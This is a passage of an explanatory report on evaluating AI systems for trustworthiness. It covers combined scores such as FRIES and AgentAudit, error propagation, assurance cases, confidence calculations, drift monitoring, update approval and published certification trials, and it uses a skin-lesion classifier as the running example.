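|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Second classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Third classifier | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All three classifiers are Pareto optimal. Whatever the weights, either the first or the second scores at least 0.60, so the third never ranks first under any sampled weights. A clinic that wanted to avoid any serious weakness could still reasonably prefer the third. For safety-critical use, Pareto comparison works better as a first filter, and preference sampling works better as a way to check how much the choice depends on the weights.

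### Scores with a stop rule

Some proposals keep a single score but add a rule to prevent good results from hiding a severe failure. In *Benchmarking Trust*, Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues describe the FRIES Trust Score as the first metric for the trustworthiness of models and datasets. It is based on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible faults. They rate each fault from 1 to 10 for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings.

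FRIES stands for fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. For each of these aspects, the assessor picks one to three risks from a list and gives each risk three ratings from 0 to 10. High ratings are good here, so 10 means an impossible event, a negligible effect or certain detection. The score for a risk is

∛(O × S × D)

where O is the rating for occurrence, S for significance and D for detection. For the lesion classifier, a missed melanoma might get 5 for a low probability, 1 for an extremely severe effect and 5 for a low chance of detection, which gives about 2.9. The assessor averages the risks within each aspect and then takes a weighted average of the five aspects.

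Ten machine learning researchers tried the score on three datasets and three models.

| Rated item | What it is | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LARa | Recordings of movements in warehouse work, made with consent | 6.89 |
| YOLO | Model that detects objects in images | 5.81 |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities | 5.05 |
| GoogleNet | Model that classifies images | 4.42 |
| GPT-3 | Language model | 3.19 |
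| DukeMTMC | Footage of pedestrians filmed without their knowledge | 3.12 |

DukeMTMC's last place is plausible, since its creators withdrew it over privacy violations. But the raters disagreed more about this dataset than about any other item, and two of them gave it a 5. Their ratings of YOLO's safety covered almost the whole scale, and some said they found it hard to tell a 4 from a 5. Rutinowski and colleagues consider the score useful and reliable, though they admit that the trial was small and the spread of ratings should be smaller. Even close agreement among ten colleagues wouldn't show that systems with high scores cause less harm.

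The score's arithmetic is also questionable. The ratings are ordinal, but multiplying them treats a 2 as twice a 1, which nobody has established. The score also depends on the weights. In one example, the Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* gives software for selecting job applicants a score of 6.24 without stating the weights. Equal weights would give 6.14.

A rating of 0, given for example to a risk with unacceptable effects, triggers the stop rule. According to the paper's text, a model with a zero in any aspect should not be trusted at all, and the Lamarr Institute says the overall score becomes 0. However, the algorithm printed in the paper sets only the affected aspect to 0. If the other four aspects score 10 and the weights are equal, the total is still 8. Users of the score therefore need to know which version produced it.

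*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using tools. The total is a weighted average of ten scores from 0 to 100, but it is capped at 30 if the score for security, for staying faithful to what the tools returned or for following the expected course of execution is 29.9 or lower. Security has a weight of only 8%, so without the cap an agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get 92.

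The cap solves that problem but makes the total jump when the security score reaches 30. If all other scores are perfect, raising the security score from 29.9 to 30 raises the total from 30 to 94.4, although no test could reliably distinguish those two security scores. The cap also doesn't apply to other important scores, so an agent with 0 for alignment, which measures whether its reasoning about harmful requests is sound, could still reach a total of 90. Nag and colleagues say they have not yet calibrated their weights empirically.

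### How uncertainty carries into the total

Each metric has a margin of error, so the total has one too. For a weighted sum, the variance of the total (the square of its standard error) is

Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where wᵢ is the weight of metric *i*, σᵢ is its standard error and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of metrics *i* and *j*. The second sum covers each pair once. For other smooth functions, the delta method gives an approximation by replacing each weight with the rate at which the total changes when that metric changes slightly.

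*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) shows why the errors in different metrics may not be independent. Testers often calculate all the metrics on the same sample, so a sample that happens to contain many easy cases can raise several metrics together. Many people would leave out the second sum, which assumes that the errors are independent.

Suppose the clinic requires an average score of at least 0.66, and each of system B's three scores has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for B's average runs from about 0.67 to 0.73, and B passes. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.75, and the clinic can't be confident that B meets the requirement. If the errors are negatively correlated, assuming independence makes the interval too wide, and a good system could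 fail as a result.

Testers can avoid estimating each correlation separately by using a paired bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, allowing repeats, and recalculate every metric and the total on it. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the original total is. In simulations where Sokolov and colleagues knew the true score, 95% intervals from this method contained it 94.1% to 97.1% of the time, compared with 80.2% to 99.8% for intervals that assumed independence.

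The metric with the fewest cases can contribute most of the uncertainty in a combined score. If fairness has a standard error of 0.1 and the other two scores each have one of 0.02, fairness accounts for about 93% of the variance of an equally weighted average when the errors are independent. Thousands more photographs of light skin would barely make the average more precise, so the clinic needs more photographs of confirmed cancers on dark skin.

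System A's minimum depends only on its fairness score, so the other two scores add no uncertainty. System B's three scores are tied, and measurement error will usually put at least one below its true value. If all three true values are 0.70, with independent standard errors of 0.03, the lowest measured score will average about 0.675. A minimum rule therefore slightly underrates balanced systems. The delta method also doesn't work at a tie.

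None of these intervals includes uncertainty about the weights or scales. An assessor who reports "0.70, plus or minus 0.05" should also report how much the total changes under other reasonable weights and scales.

### Should there be a single score at all?

Systems A and B can both score 0.70 even when the difference between them matters to a patient with dark skin. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) keeps its eight dimensions separate because a single number would compress them too much. It also prescribes no ideal profile, since the right one depends on the organisation. A safety-critical organisation may need the highest level of assurance and give its AI agents little authority, while a start-up might reasonably accept less assurance and give its agents more authority.

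Critics have three main complaints about a single score. It adds up things with no common unit, such as missed cancers and unclear explanations. Its arithmetic obscures value judgements, and it lets strength in one dimension offset a serious failure in another.

Defenders can reply that every decision weighs these dimensions anyway. A clinic that buys system A has accepted its poor fairness in return for better reliability and transparency, even if nobody wrote down a weight. Explicit weights at least let other people see and criticise that trade-off. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) acknowledges that weights and aggregation rules depend on the context and the designer. It argues that providers should declare and justify them in a standard format, so that authorities can compare trade-offs across providers and over time.

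The clinic can't avoid weighing the dimensions, as the reply says, but it doesn't need a general formula. To choose between A and B, it only has to decide whether the gains in reliability and transparency justify this loss of fairness. Discussing what that means for patients is easier than agreeing on the value of 0.1 points of fairness. People also tend to quote a score without its weights, for example in a sales brochure. Scores are most useful for ranking many products after the clinic has excluded those that miss a minimum in any dimension. The clinic should publish the separate results next to the total.

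Developers can also use a profile to identify what to repair. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito assessed a system that helps clinicians manage chronic disease, and listed specific gaps. Clinicians had no way to record why they had overridden a recommendation, their responses were too slow under heavy load, and unusual recommendations often lacked a clear explanation. De Santis and Esposito also found that some improvements could conflict, since more detailed logs can slow human oversight and fuller explanations can slow the system. They advise setting an explicit target for each quality and monitoring it, so that staff notice when improving one makes another worse.

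### Comparing the remaining risks

Poretschkin and colleagues offer a more structured way to reach a verdict without a score. After examining a dimension, the assessor judges its residual risks together as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. Only dimensions with a medium or high protection requirement count. The verdict on the whole application then follows from these rules:

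| Residual risks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Negligible in every dimension | Trustworthy |
| Unacceptable in at least one dimension | Not trustworthy |
| None unacceptable, but some non-negligible | Possibly trustworthy, if reducing them would create or increase risks in another dimension and the developer justifies the priority chosen |

The rule on unacceptable risks sets a pass mark for every dimension. The third row allows the assessor to use judgement, but they have to explain it in detail. For example, if a bank uses a model that experts can interpret but that predicts creditworthiness less well than a more opaque one, the assessor might accept the loss of performance after careful consideration. Poretschkin and colleagues also mention that more transparency can help attackers, and that controls that let people intervene can create new ways to manipulate a system.

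Fairness and data protection conflict in the lesion classifier. To use separate thresholds for different skin tones, or even to check for a gap between them, the clinic has to record each patient's skin tone with the photograph. Both dimensions have a high protection requirement. The clinic might decide that finding more cancers justifies keeping this information if it restricts access and deletes the records when it no longer needs them. A formula could give the same answer, but patients can learn from a written argument why the clinic keeps their data.

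For systems A and B, the verdict depends on what a fairness score of 0.3 means for patients. If A misses so many cancers on dark skin that the residual risk is unacceptable, its strengths elsewhere are irrelevant. If the risk is serious but acceptable, the developer has to show that reducing it would increase another risk. B is some evidence of such a conflict because it is fairer but less reliable, though it isn't proof, since a third developer might achieve 0.9 on both.

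Under these rules, two applications with equally large residual risks can get different verdicts. An application should not count as trustworthy if its developer leaves a moderate privacy risk in place to save money, but it may pass if removing the same risk would make the program less reliable. Patients face the same danger in both cases, but the rules give developers a reason to fix whatever they can, much as the ALARP principle does.

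The main weakness is that it is hard to check whether a conflict is unavoidable, because the assessor depends on the developer's account of the alternatives. The assessor can ask for the results of the alternatives the developer tried, such as the sensitivity and the gap between groups at several thresholds. Assessors could also disagree about where "non-negligible" ends and "unacceptable" begins, because the catalogue gives no numerical boundary. Fixing the pass marks before testing helps with this.

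Poretschkin and colleagues want the organisation operating the AI to consider the interests of all key stakeholders and to name an authority that confirms the outcome and takes responsibility for the remaining risks. In the clinic, this authority could be a board that includes dermatologists and patients. The board's written reasons can then go into the assurance case, the argument that links the results to a final claim about the system.

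## Deciding whether to accept the system and keeping the decision valid

The clinic's board now has the test report, the reader study, the results for each skin-tone group and the developer's reasons for each trade-off. An assurance case arranges this material into an argument. The top claim is the one the board has to accept or reject. The narrower claims below it should together make it true, and the evidence goes below those. The developer also writes down the assumptions behind each step. When the top claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

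Britain introduced safety cases after a government committee concluded in the 1970s that prescribing specific safety measures had not made workplaces safe. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Holloway (2016), the committee reached this conclusion because companies complied without thinking about their own risks and the rules were often out of date around the time they took effect. With a safety case, the company has to make its own argument for safety, and someone else judges it. NCC Group (2024), a British security and assurance company, wants the evaluator to finish with a plain verdict, such as "adequately safe" or "unsafe".

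### An assurance case for the lesion classifier

Suppose the top claim is that dermatologists who use the program at this clinic will miss at most 20 of its 2,000 malignant lesions a year. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The program flags at least 95% of malignant lesions | It missed 15 of 500 in a test | The test lesions came from other clinics |
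| Dermatologists catch 80% of the program's misses | They caught 48 of 60 in a reader study | They may be less careful on a busy day |
| Dermatologists hardly ever dismiss a correct flag | They accepted 300 correct flags in a row | Most flags are false alarms, so they may stop taking flags seriously |
| The program works for every skin tone | It missed 3 of 40 cancers on dark skin | With so few cases, the true miss rate could be 18% |
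| The clinic will notice if performance drops | A monitoring plan | Some missed cancers never come to light |

The program meets the pass mark in the first row, but it may not do as well at the clinic, which sees a different mix of cancers. Suppose the developer correctly reported a test at three university hospitals, where 61 of the 500 malignant lesions were squamous cell carcinomas. The program missed nine of these and six of the other 439. At the clinic, squamous cell carcinomas make up 40% of malignant lesions. If the program misses the same share of each type there, it will miss about 134 cancers a year and its sensitivity will be 93.3%. Dermatologists who catch 80% of those misses will still overlook about 27 cancers, more than the 20 the clinic accepts.

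A specific reason a step might fail, such as this one, is called a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, want reviewers to search for defeaters and either refute each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They also attach a "sideclaim" to a step, the condition under which the step is sound. Here the sideclaim would be that the test hospitals resemble the clinic in their cameras and their mix of cancers. This sideclaim needs its own evidence, and the clinic's records would have shown it was false.

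### Notations and methods

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw an assurance case. Claims appear as "goals" and evidence as "solutions", and a "strategy" explains how several sub-goals support the goal above them. Other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications. A reader can quickly spot a goal with no evidence under it, but much of the diagram's meaning is informal. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts have to judge whether a goal needs all of its sub-goals or only one.

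AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies safety cases to machine learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a GSN template that developers fill in for their own system. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system. NHS Digital has written *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* for manufacturers who use AMLAS in medicine.

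AMLAS requires developers to make a separate argument that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a road-sign detector for British cars, whose images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The developers remove signs that don't exist in Britain and argue that the two cameras perform comparably. This is the same kind of gap as between the university hospitals and the clinic. The template makes the gap visible, but an assessor still has to decide how similar the two cameras must be.

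For the final check, Paterson and colleagues want data that the development team has never seen, with a higher share of difficult cases, such as signs in fog, than occurs naturally. This is a good way to find failures, but the error rate on such data doesn't estimate the error rate in use, so the lesion classifier would also need a test on a random sample. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models, so the clinic's chatbot would need a different method.

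UL 4600 is an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It does not cover the lesion classifier, but its approach is instructive. It lists topics that a safety case must address and leaves the design process to the developer. According to the scope text on GlobalSpec, developers have to consider the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training data. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor must be independent but can work for the same company as the developer, and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. A weak test can therefore remain in a complete case unless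 the developer's own experts notice it.

### Putting a number on confidence

A board's confidence in an argument matters because the argument may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a formula for the overall risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

The expected risk is P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂, where P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the dermatologists would miss 15 cancers a year if the argument is correct and 80 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the expected number of missed cancers is 21.5 a year, which is over the limit of 20. The board would need to be just over 92% confident to meet the limit.

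Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate P from the parts of the argument. One is a Bayesian network, in which every claim has a probability that depends on the claims and evidence below it. Assessors enter probabilities for the evidence and for each link, and software calculates the probability of the top claim. A carefully built network can account for dependence, for example between two tests that used the same flawed images.

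Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Herd and colleagues use a related system called subjective logic, in which belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, they are usually

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With four pieces of evidence for and four against, belief and disbelief are both 0.4 and uncertainty is 0.2. A single probability would be 50% in both cases, but the board needs to collect evidence in the first case and resolve a conflict in the second.

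Herd and colleagues treat assumptions as conditions that confidence in a claim depends on. Suppose the board is 70% confident that the test hospitals resemble the clinic. It is 95% confident in the program's sensitivity if they do and 40% confident if they don't. Leaving out the uncertainty terms, its overall confidence is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%, rather than the 95% it might have stated from the test report alone.

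### The counterexamples and the replies

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence, most of them using Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. They found counterexamples to nine. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the purpose.

One counterexample is a system with 21 hazards, where good evidence shows that engineers have dealt with each one and the calculated support for the system's safety is 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard strongly negative, the support fell only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. When they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the support dropped to 0.08.

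With another technique, lowering confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In the clinic, this would be like remaining 86% confident in the program after learning that nobody had looked for reasons it might miss a cancer.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any technique works. One team had tested its method on 31 students, but apparently used the same answers to set up the method and to check it. Another had relied on opinion rather than a test, surveying 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) had already criticised earlier Bayesian proposals for not justifying how they pass confidence from one claim to the next.

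Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after they have dealt with the defeaters and judged the argument logically sound. Strongly negative evidence about one hazard would then stop the assessment before anyone calculated a total. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply confidence in each step by confidence in its sideclaim. If confidence is 90% in the other claims but only 0.1% in the hazard list, the result is 0.09%.

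Their method also depends on why a claim has several supports. If two kinds of evidence independently support the same claim, the assessor multiplies the doubts. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from analysing the code, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. Two tests of the lesion classifier that each justify 90% confidence would together justify 99% if they were independent, but if both used the ISIC images, the second might add nothing and the combined confidence could still be 90%.

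If the supporting claims cover separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards, the assessor averages the confidence in each claim, weighted by its share of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that equal weights can distort this average. In an example they call contrived, two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Under their formula, the average stays at 72.5% if the ten new claims together keep the original claim's share of the risk. The assessor then has to estimate those shares, which may be difficult.

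These replies address the main counterexamples, but mostly by relying less on the calculation. People first decide whether each step is sound, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the number as an additional tool, for instance to find weak steps or compare two arguments. They don't show that arguments with a calculated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. They also note that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, despite engineers' concerns about its seals in cold weather. The clinic's board can reasonably use the formula to see that it needs about 92% confidence, and then ask which doubts keep it from being that confident. But it shouldn't accept the program just because someone has calculated 93%.

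### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it is reasonable | Example for the lesion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | No serious doubt remains for the stated use | A test on the clinic's own patients confirms the pass marks |
| Accept for a narrower use | The evidence is good for part of the application domain | Use the program only for suspected melanomas |
| Accept with monitoring | Only experience can settle a remaining doubt, and staff would notice a problem before it did much harm | Use it for six months while measuring how many of its misses dermatologists catch |
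| Refuse | A serious doubt remains and neither restriction nor monitoring would control it | Dermatologists miss more cancers with the program than without it |

Restricting a system to a narrower use works only if people can recognise which cases fall outside it. A dermatologist may submit a squamous cell carcinoma that looks like a melanoma, even though the restriction excludes it. The developer should test how often this happens before relying on the restriction.

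"Accept with monitoring" is the easiest decision to abuse, because it lets a board postpone a difficult question. The board should state in advance which result would end the trial, who can switch the program off and how dermatologists will work without it. Refusing the program can also harm patients, if it would have found cancers that the clinic now misses.

The developer decides whether to offer the product, an outside body or regulator may have to approve it, and the clinic decides whether to use it on its patients. Approval doesn't settle the clinic's decision, since the regulator may never have seen the clinic's cameras or its mix of cancers. Authorities can also intervene later. Stettinger and colleagues explain that the draft AI Act let them restrict, withdraw or recall a system that posed a risk, even if it complied with the rules, and the adopted Act kept these powers.

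The residual risk falls first on patients, whose cancers go untreated. The clinic and the developer may have to pay compensation, depending on national law and their contract. The people who accept the risk are mostly not the ones it could kill, which is a strong reason to record who approved what.

### How evidence expires

The board's decision can become wrong even if nobody changes the program. A new camera might change the photographs, or a neighbouring hospital might close its skin clinic and send over older patients with different cancers. Dermatologists who checked every result carefully in the first month may be less careful by the twelfth. Changes like these in a system's data or surroundings are often called drift.

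Ideally, the clinic would track sensitivity directly, but true diagnoses can take weeks or months. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest also monitoring the input photographs. A neural network condenses each photograph into a few features, and statistical tests compare recent photographs with those from the original test. If they differ, the clinic checks the program on recent lesions with known diagnoses to see whether the change harms its performance.

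There is a mathematical reason to watch the inputs. If the relation between photographs and diagnoses stays the same, the program's error rate can't change by more than the distance between the old and new distributions of inputs:

|error before − error after| ≤ distance

The distance here is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of inputs. In the earlier example, squamous cell carcinomas made up 12% of malignant lesions in the test and 40% at the clinic. If nothing else differs, the distance is 28 percentage points, but the miss rate rises by only 3.7 points, from 3% to 6.7%. The bound is correct but loose, so a large shift is a reason to investigate, not proof of a problem. Monitoring the inputs also can't detect dermatologists becoming careless.

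The clinic could also monitor the share of lesions flagged, which doesn't require diagnoses. The program flags about 225 lesions a week. With limits three standard deviations from the average, the alarm sounds below 183 or above 267. If specificity falls from 90% to 87%, the program flags about 57 more lesions a week, and the alarm will probably sound. But if sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%, the program flags only about four fewer, and the alarm almost certainly won't sound. The clinic therefore also needs an alarm for missed cancers.

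### A worked alarm rule

Suppose the program normally misses 3% of malignant lesions, as in the test. The clinic sees about 167 malignant lesions a month, so it expects five misses. It decides to raise the alarm if the program misses 11 or more in a month. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm:

| True miss rate | Expected misses a month | Chance of an alarm in any one month |
|---|---|---|
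| 3% (normal) | 5 | 1% |
| 5% (the limit) | 8 | 22% |
| 10% | 17 | 95% |

When the program works normally, the rule gives a false alarm about once in seven years. It detects a sharp decline quickly, but takes four or five months on average to detect a miss rate of 5%. The clinic can add a second limit of 80 misses over a year. A program with a 5% miss rate would exceed this limit about 98% of the time, and one with a 3% miss rate less than 1% of the time. After an alarm, dermatologists could work without the program until someone has found the cause.

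The rule assumes that the clinic learns of every miss. In practice, most of the misses it learns of are found because a dermatologist ordered a biopsy despite the program's answer. If dermatologists become complacent, they find fewer of the program's mistakes, and the number of known misses falls. A program that misses 6% of cancers, of which dermatologists catch 40%, produces as many known misses as one that misses 3%, of which they catch 80%. Biopsies of randomly chosen unflagged lesions would hardly help, because at 95% sensitivity only about 100 of the 88,300 unflagged lesions a year are malignant, and a sample of 2,000 would contain about two. The clinic would do better to record cancers that doctors diagnose later in patients the program cleared, and to repeat the reader study regularly.

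A change in the data can make predictions much worse, as in the study of COVID-19 data mentioned earlier. In that study, standard tests for such changes couldn't tell harmful ones from harmless ones, so the clinic also needs to check performance on new diagnoses whenever the inputs change.

### Which updates need a fresh test

Developers can respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data, but Schweighofer and colleagues warn that this invalidates the original statistical test, which applies only to the exact model tested. A neural network can also lose old abilities when it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. After retraining on photographs from a new camera, the lesion classifier might do worse on those from the old one.

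Smaller changes may affect only part of the evidence:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Security fix that leaves the model alone | Run stored photographs and check that every output is identical |
| Lower threshold for flagging | The specificity test and the reader study; sensitivity can't fall |
| New way of displaying the output | The reader study |
| New camera | Sensitivity and specificity on the new camera's photographs |
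| Retrained model | Every performance test, on new lesions |

Testing version after version also raises the chance that a poor model passes by luck above the 5% allowed for a single test. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer tests each version in order at the full 5%, but after one failure no later version can pass. That is very strict for a product with regular updates.

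The alternative, called the fallback procedure, divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance. With five versions and 1% for each, the first version is tested at the 1% level. If it passes, its share carries over and the second version is tested at 2%. If that passes too, the third is tested at 3%. If the third fails, the accumulated share is lost and the fourth starts again at 1%. In a test that allows no misses, showing a miss rate below 5% takes 90 malignant lesions at the 1% level and 69 at the 3% level. Each pass therefore makes the next test slightly easier, but every version still needs new cases.

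### Approving updates in advance

US regulators let developers of medical devices settle some of these questions beforehand. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on plans for updating AI in medical devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), explains that once the agency has reviewed such a plan as part of an application, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says the plan has three parts. The columns on the right show what each part might contain for the lesion classifier.

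| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain the model once a year to support new cameras |
| Method for developing, validating and introducing them | Test on 500 new malignant lesions, allow at most 16 misses, and check old cameras and every skin-tone group separately |
| Assessment of their impact | Fewer missed cancers with new cameras, but a risk of more with old ones |

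Such a plan sets pass marks in advance for versions that don't exist yet. The manufacturer must still test each new version but doesn't have to submit a new application for it, so the plan's value depends on how demanding its second part is. A plan that allowed the developer to test on the same 500 lesions every year would soon provide little protection. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application. For example, if the developer wanted the program to start discharging patients without a dermatologist, the catch rate in the original case would no longer apply, and the board would have to begin again with the risk rating.

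## What complete assessments have found

Few people have published a complete assessment of a real AI system. One of the most detailed is *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), which applies the Fraunhofer catalogue to a program that recognises emotions in faces.

The program is part of RIOT, an interactive film about a riot. A webcam photographs the visitor's face, the program classifies their expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film continues differently depending on the result. Emotion recognition is on the AI Act's high-risk list, although a mistake here has little effect beyond making the film worse.

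### From a failed attempt to a pass

In 2025, Autischer and colleagues tried to certify the original program and concluded they couldn't. Its developers had moved on to other work, so nobody could repair faults or complete the documentation. The team had to assume which model the installation used. They judged from the documents that the program performed well enough for its purpose, though it needed robustness tests. Fairness was the bigger problem because nobody had defined groups or metrics for it.

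For the second attempt, they rebuilt the program and tested it themselves. The first version, meant to reproduce the original, got 53.88% of validation images right, about twice what guessing among four emotions would achieve. But its average confidence was only about 27%, and its entropy was 1.38, just below the maximum of ln 4 (about 1.386), which occurs when each of the four labels has a probability of 25%. The model therefore gave the four emotions nearly equal probabilities, even though its first choice was often right.

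Autischer and colleagues had not found this problem in the documents, and they cite that as a reason to test models directly. Their argument is sound, but the problem may have come from rebuilding the network. The rebuilt network had about 1,700 adjustable parameters, while the 2025 paper lists 15,640 for the original.

They then trained a much larger network on more images and added each person's gender, race and age group to the data.

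| | Rebuilt baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the gain of 14 percentage points is approximate. The pass mark was 60%, and the team concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

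### How much the pass proves

Autischer and colleagues don't explain why 60% accuracy is enough. The threshold lies between the two models' results, so readers can't tell whether it reflects the risk or what the model could achieve. They could have based the threshold on how the system would be used. For example, if the film read each visitor's face five times, 60% accuracy would mean misreading it twice on average, and the artist could judge whether the film still worked.

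For fairness there was no numerical limit at all.

| Group or condition | Accuracy | How the team judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 69.78% / 66.22% | Acceptable gap |
| Caucasian / Asian / African-American | Nearly 70% / 67% / 62% | Acceptable gap |
| Under 70 / 70 and over | Above 68% / 45.61% | Known limitation |
| Blurred images | 54.89% | Acceptable, because the installation can control blur |

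The gap between age groups is almost three times the largest racial gap, and accuracy for people aged 70 and over is well below 60%. The team could not find more training images of older people and noted that this group was not the installation's main audience. They said developers would have to solve the problem before certifying the system for other uses. Accepting the gap is defensible for a film, but an assessor who required 60% accuracy for every age group would have failed the model on these results.

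The rise in confidence is also a doubtful improvement. The baseline was underconfident by about 27 percentage points, and the improved model is overconfident by about 10. In a clinic, overconfidence could be more dangerous than underconfidence, because it gives doctors a reason to accept wrong answers.

Some of the test data were approximations. Software estimated each person's gender, race and age from the image, so its errors affect the comparisons between groups. To test the model on people wearing hijabs or caps, the team covered parts of the faces with simple shapes. Schweighofer and colleagues list a similar shortcut among the typical mistakes found in TÜV AUSTRIA's audits. Developers had used image filters to simulate operating conditions instead of collecting real examples.

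The pass covers only two of the six dimensions. The team had also rated "autonomy and control" and "data protection" as medium risks but skipped them for lack of time, although the installation films visitors' faces. The same team built the model, set the pass mark and judged the result. They acknowledge that an independent assessment would provide more validation, and they don't claim that the system complies with the AI Act.

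The trial is good evidence that the catalogue can help developers improve a system, since its questions led the team to notice missing demographic data and weak testing. It is much weaker evidence that the catalogue can separate safe systems from unsafe ones, because errors by the system tested would have had almost no consequences.

### The Zurich trials

The certAInty project in Switzerland tested its methods on skin lesions and construction vehicles. Forster and colleagues chose 35 metrics and 50 methods for testing from an initial set of more than 55 metrics and 95 methods, based on relevance, running time, computing power and the information each one required. These criteria are sensible, but a fast method that uses little computing power may still miss dangerous errors. The paper doesn't report results for each method, so readers can't tell which of the 50 found real faults.

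The lesion trial gives some idea of which methods were usable, though the evidence for each is a single example. Denzel and colleagues used SHAP, a method that shows which parts of a photograph raised or lowered the model's estimated probability that the lesion was malignant. For one melanoma, the result broadly matched the signs doctors look for, such as an irregular border. Another method produces images of the patterns the model responds to most strongly. These images looked clearly different for a well-trained model and a badly configured one, which makes the method useful for finding faults during development.

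The reliability metrics were easy to compute but sometimes gave conflicting results. With strong changes in brightness, the classifier had higher accuracy and a lower calibration error than with strong noise, but its Brier score was worse (0.45 compared with 0.36). A developer who chose the metric after the test could therefore present either disturbance as less harmful.

Denzel and colleagues named doctors and the developer as stakeholders but left out patients. They also set no pass mark, so the trial couldn't end in a verdict. They had tested their methods on products from industrial partners too, but those more realistic results remain unpublished because the partners wanted to stay anonymous. The published lesion example is unrelated to those products.

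The vehicle trial had a target of 90% average precision, which the model missed. ZHAW reports that the team also tested how weather and image distortions affected the model's reliability, and that the certification company CertX now bases its services on the framework.

Neither trial covered fairness. Forster and colleagues began with reliability and transparency because these were easier to automate, and postponed fairness partly because it has no universally accepted metrics. That is a weak reason for skin lesions, where an assessor could at least compare miss rates between skin tones.

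### Faults that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors found

TÜV AUSTRIA has audited several AI systems that were already in use. Schweighofer and colleagues describe typical mistakes at each stage of development. The right-hand column illustrates some of these mistakes using the lesion classifier.

| Mistake found in audits | What it could mean for the lesion classifier |
|---|---|
| The developers ignored a pattern in the errors because overall performance looked sufficient | The program misses most melanomas under fingernails but still reaches 95% sensitivity |
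| They trusted the model because an explanation highlighted the right object | The program highlights the lesion but misjudges it |
| They never tested the input filter separately | Nobody knows how many cancers the blur detector rejects |
| They didn't record when the backup procedure took over | The clinic can't tell how often dermatologists had to work without the program |
| They kept no history of changes to the documentation | Nobody can tell which version of the program the test report describes |

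In some cases the project itself was questionable, because a simple program with rules written by experts could have done the job.

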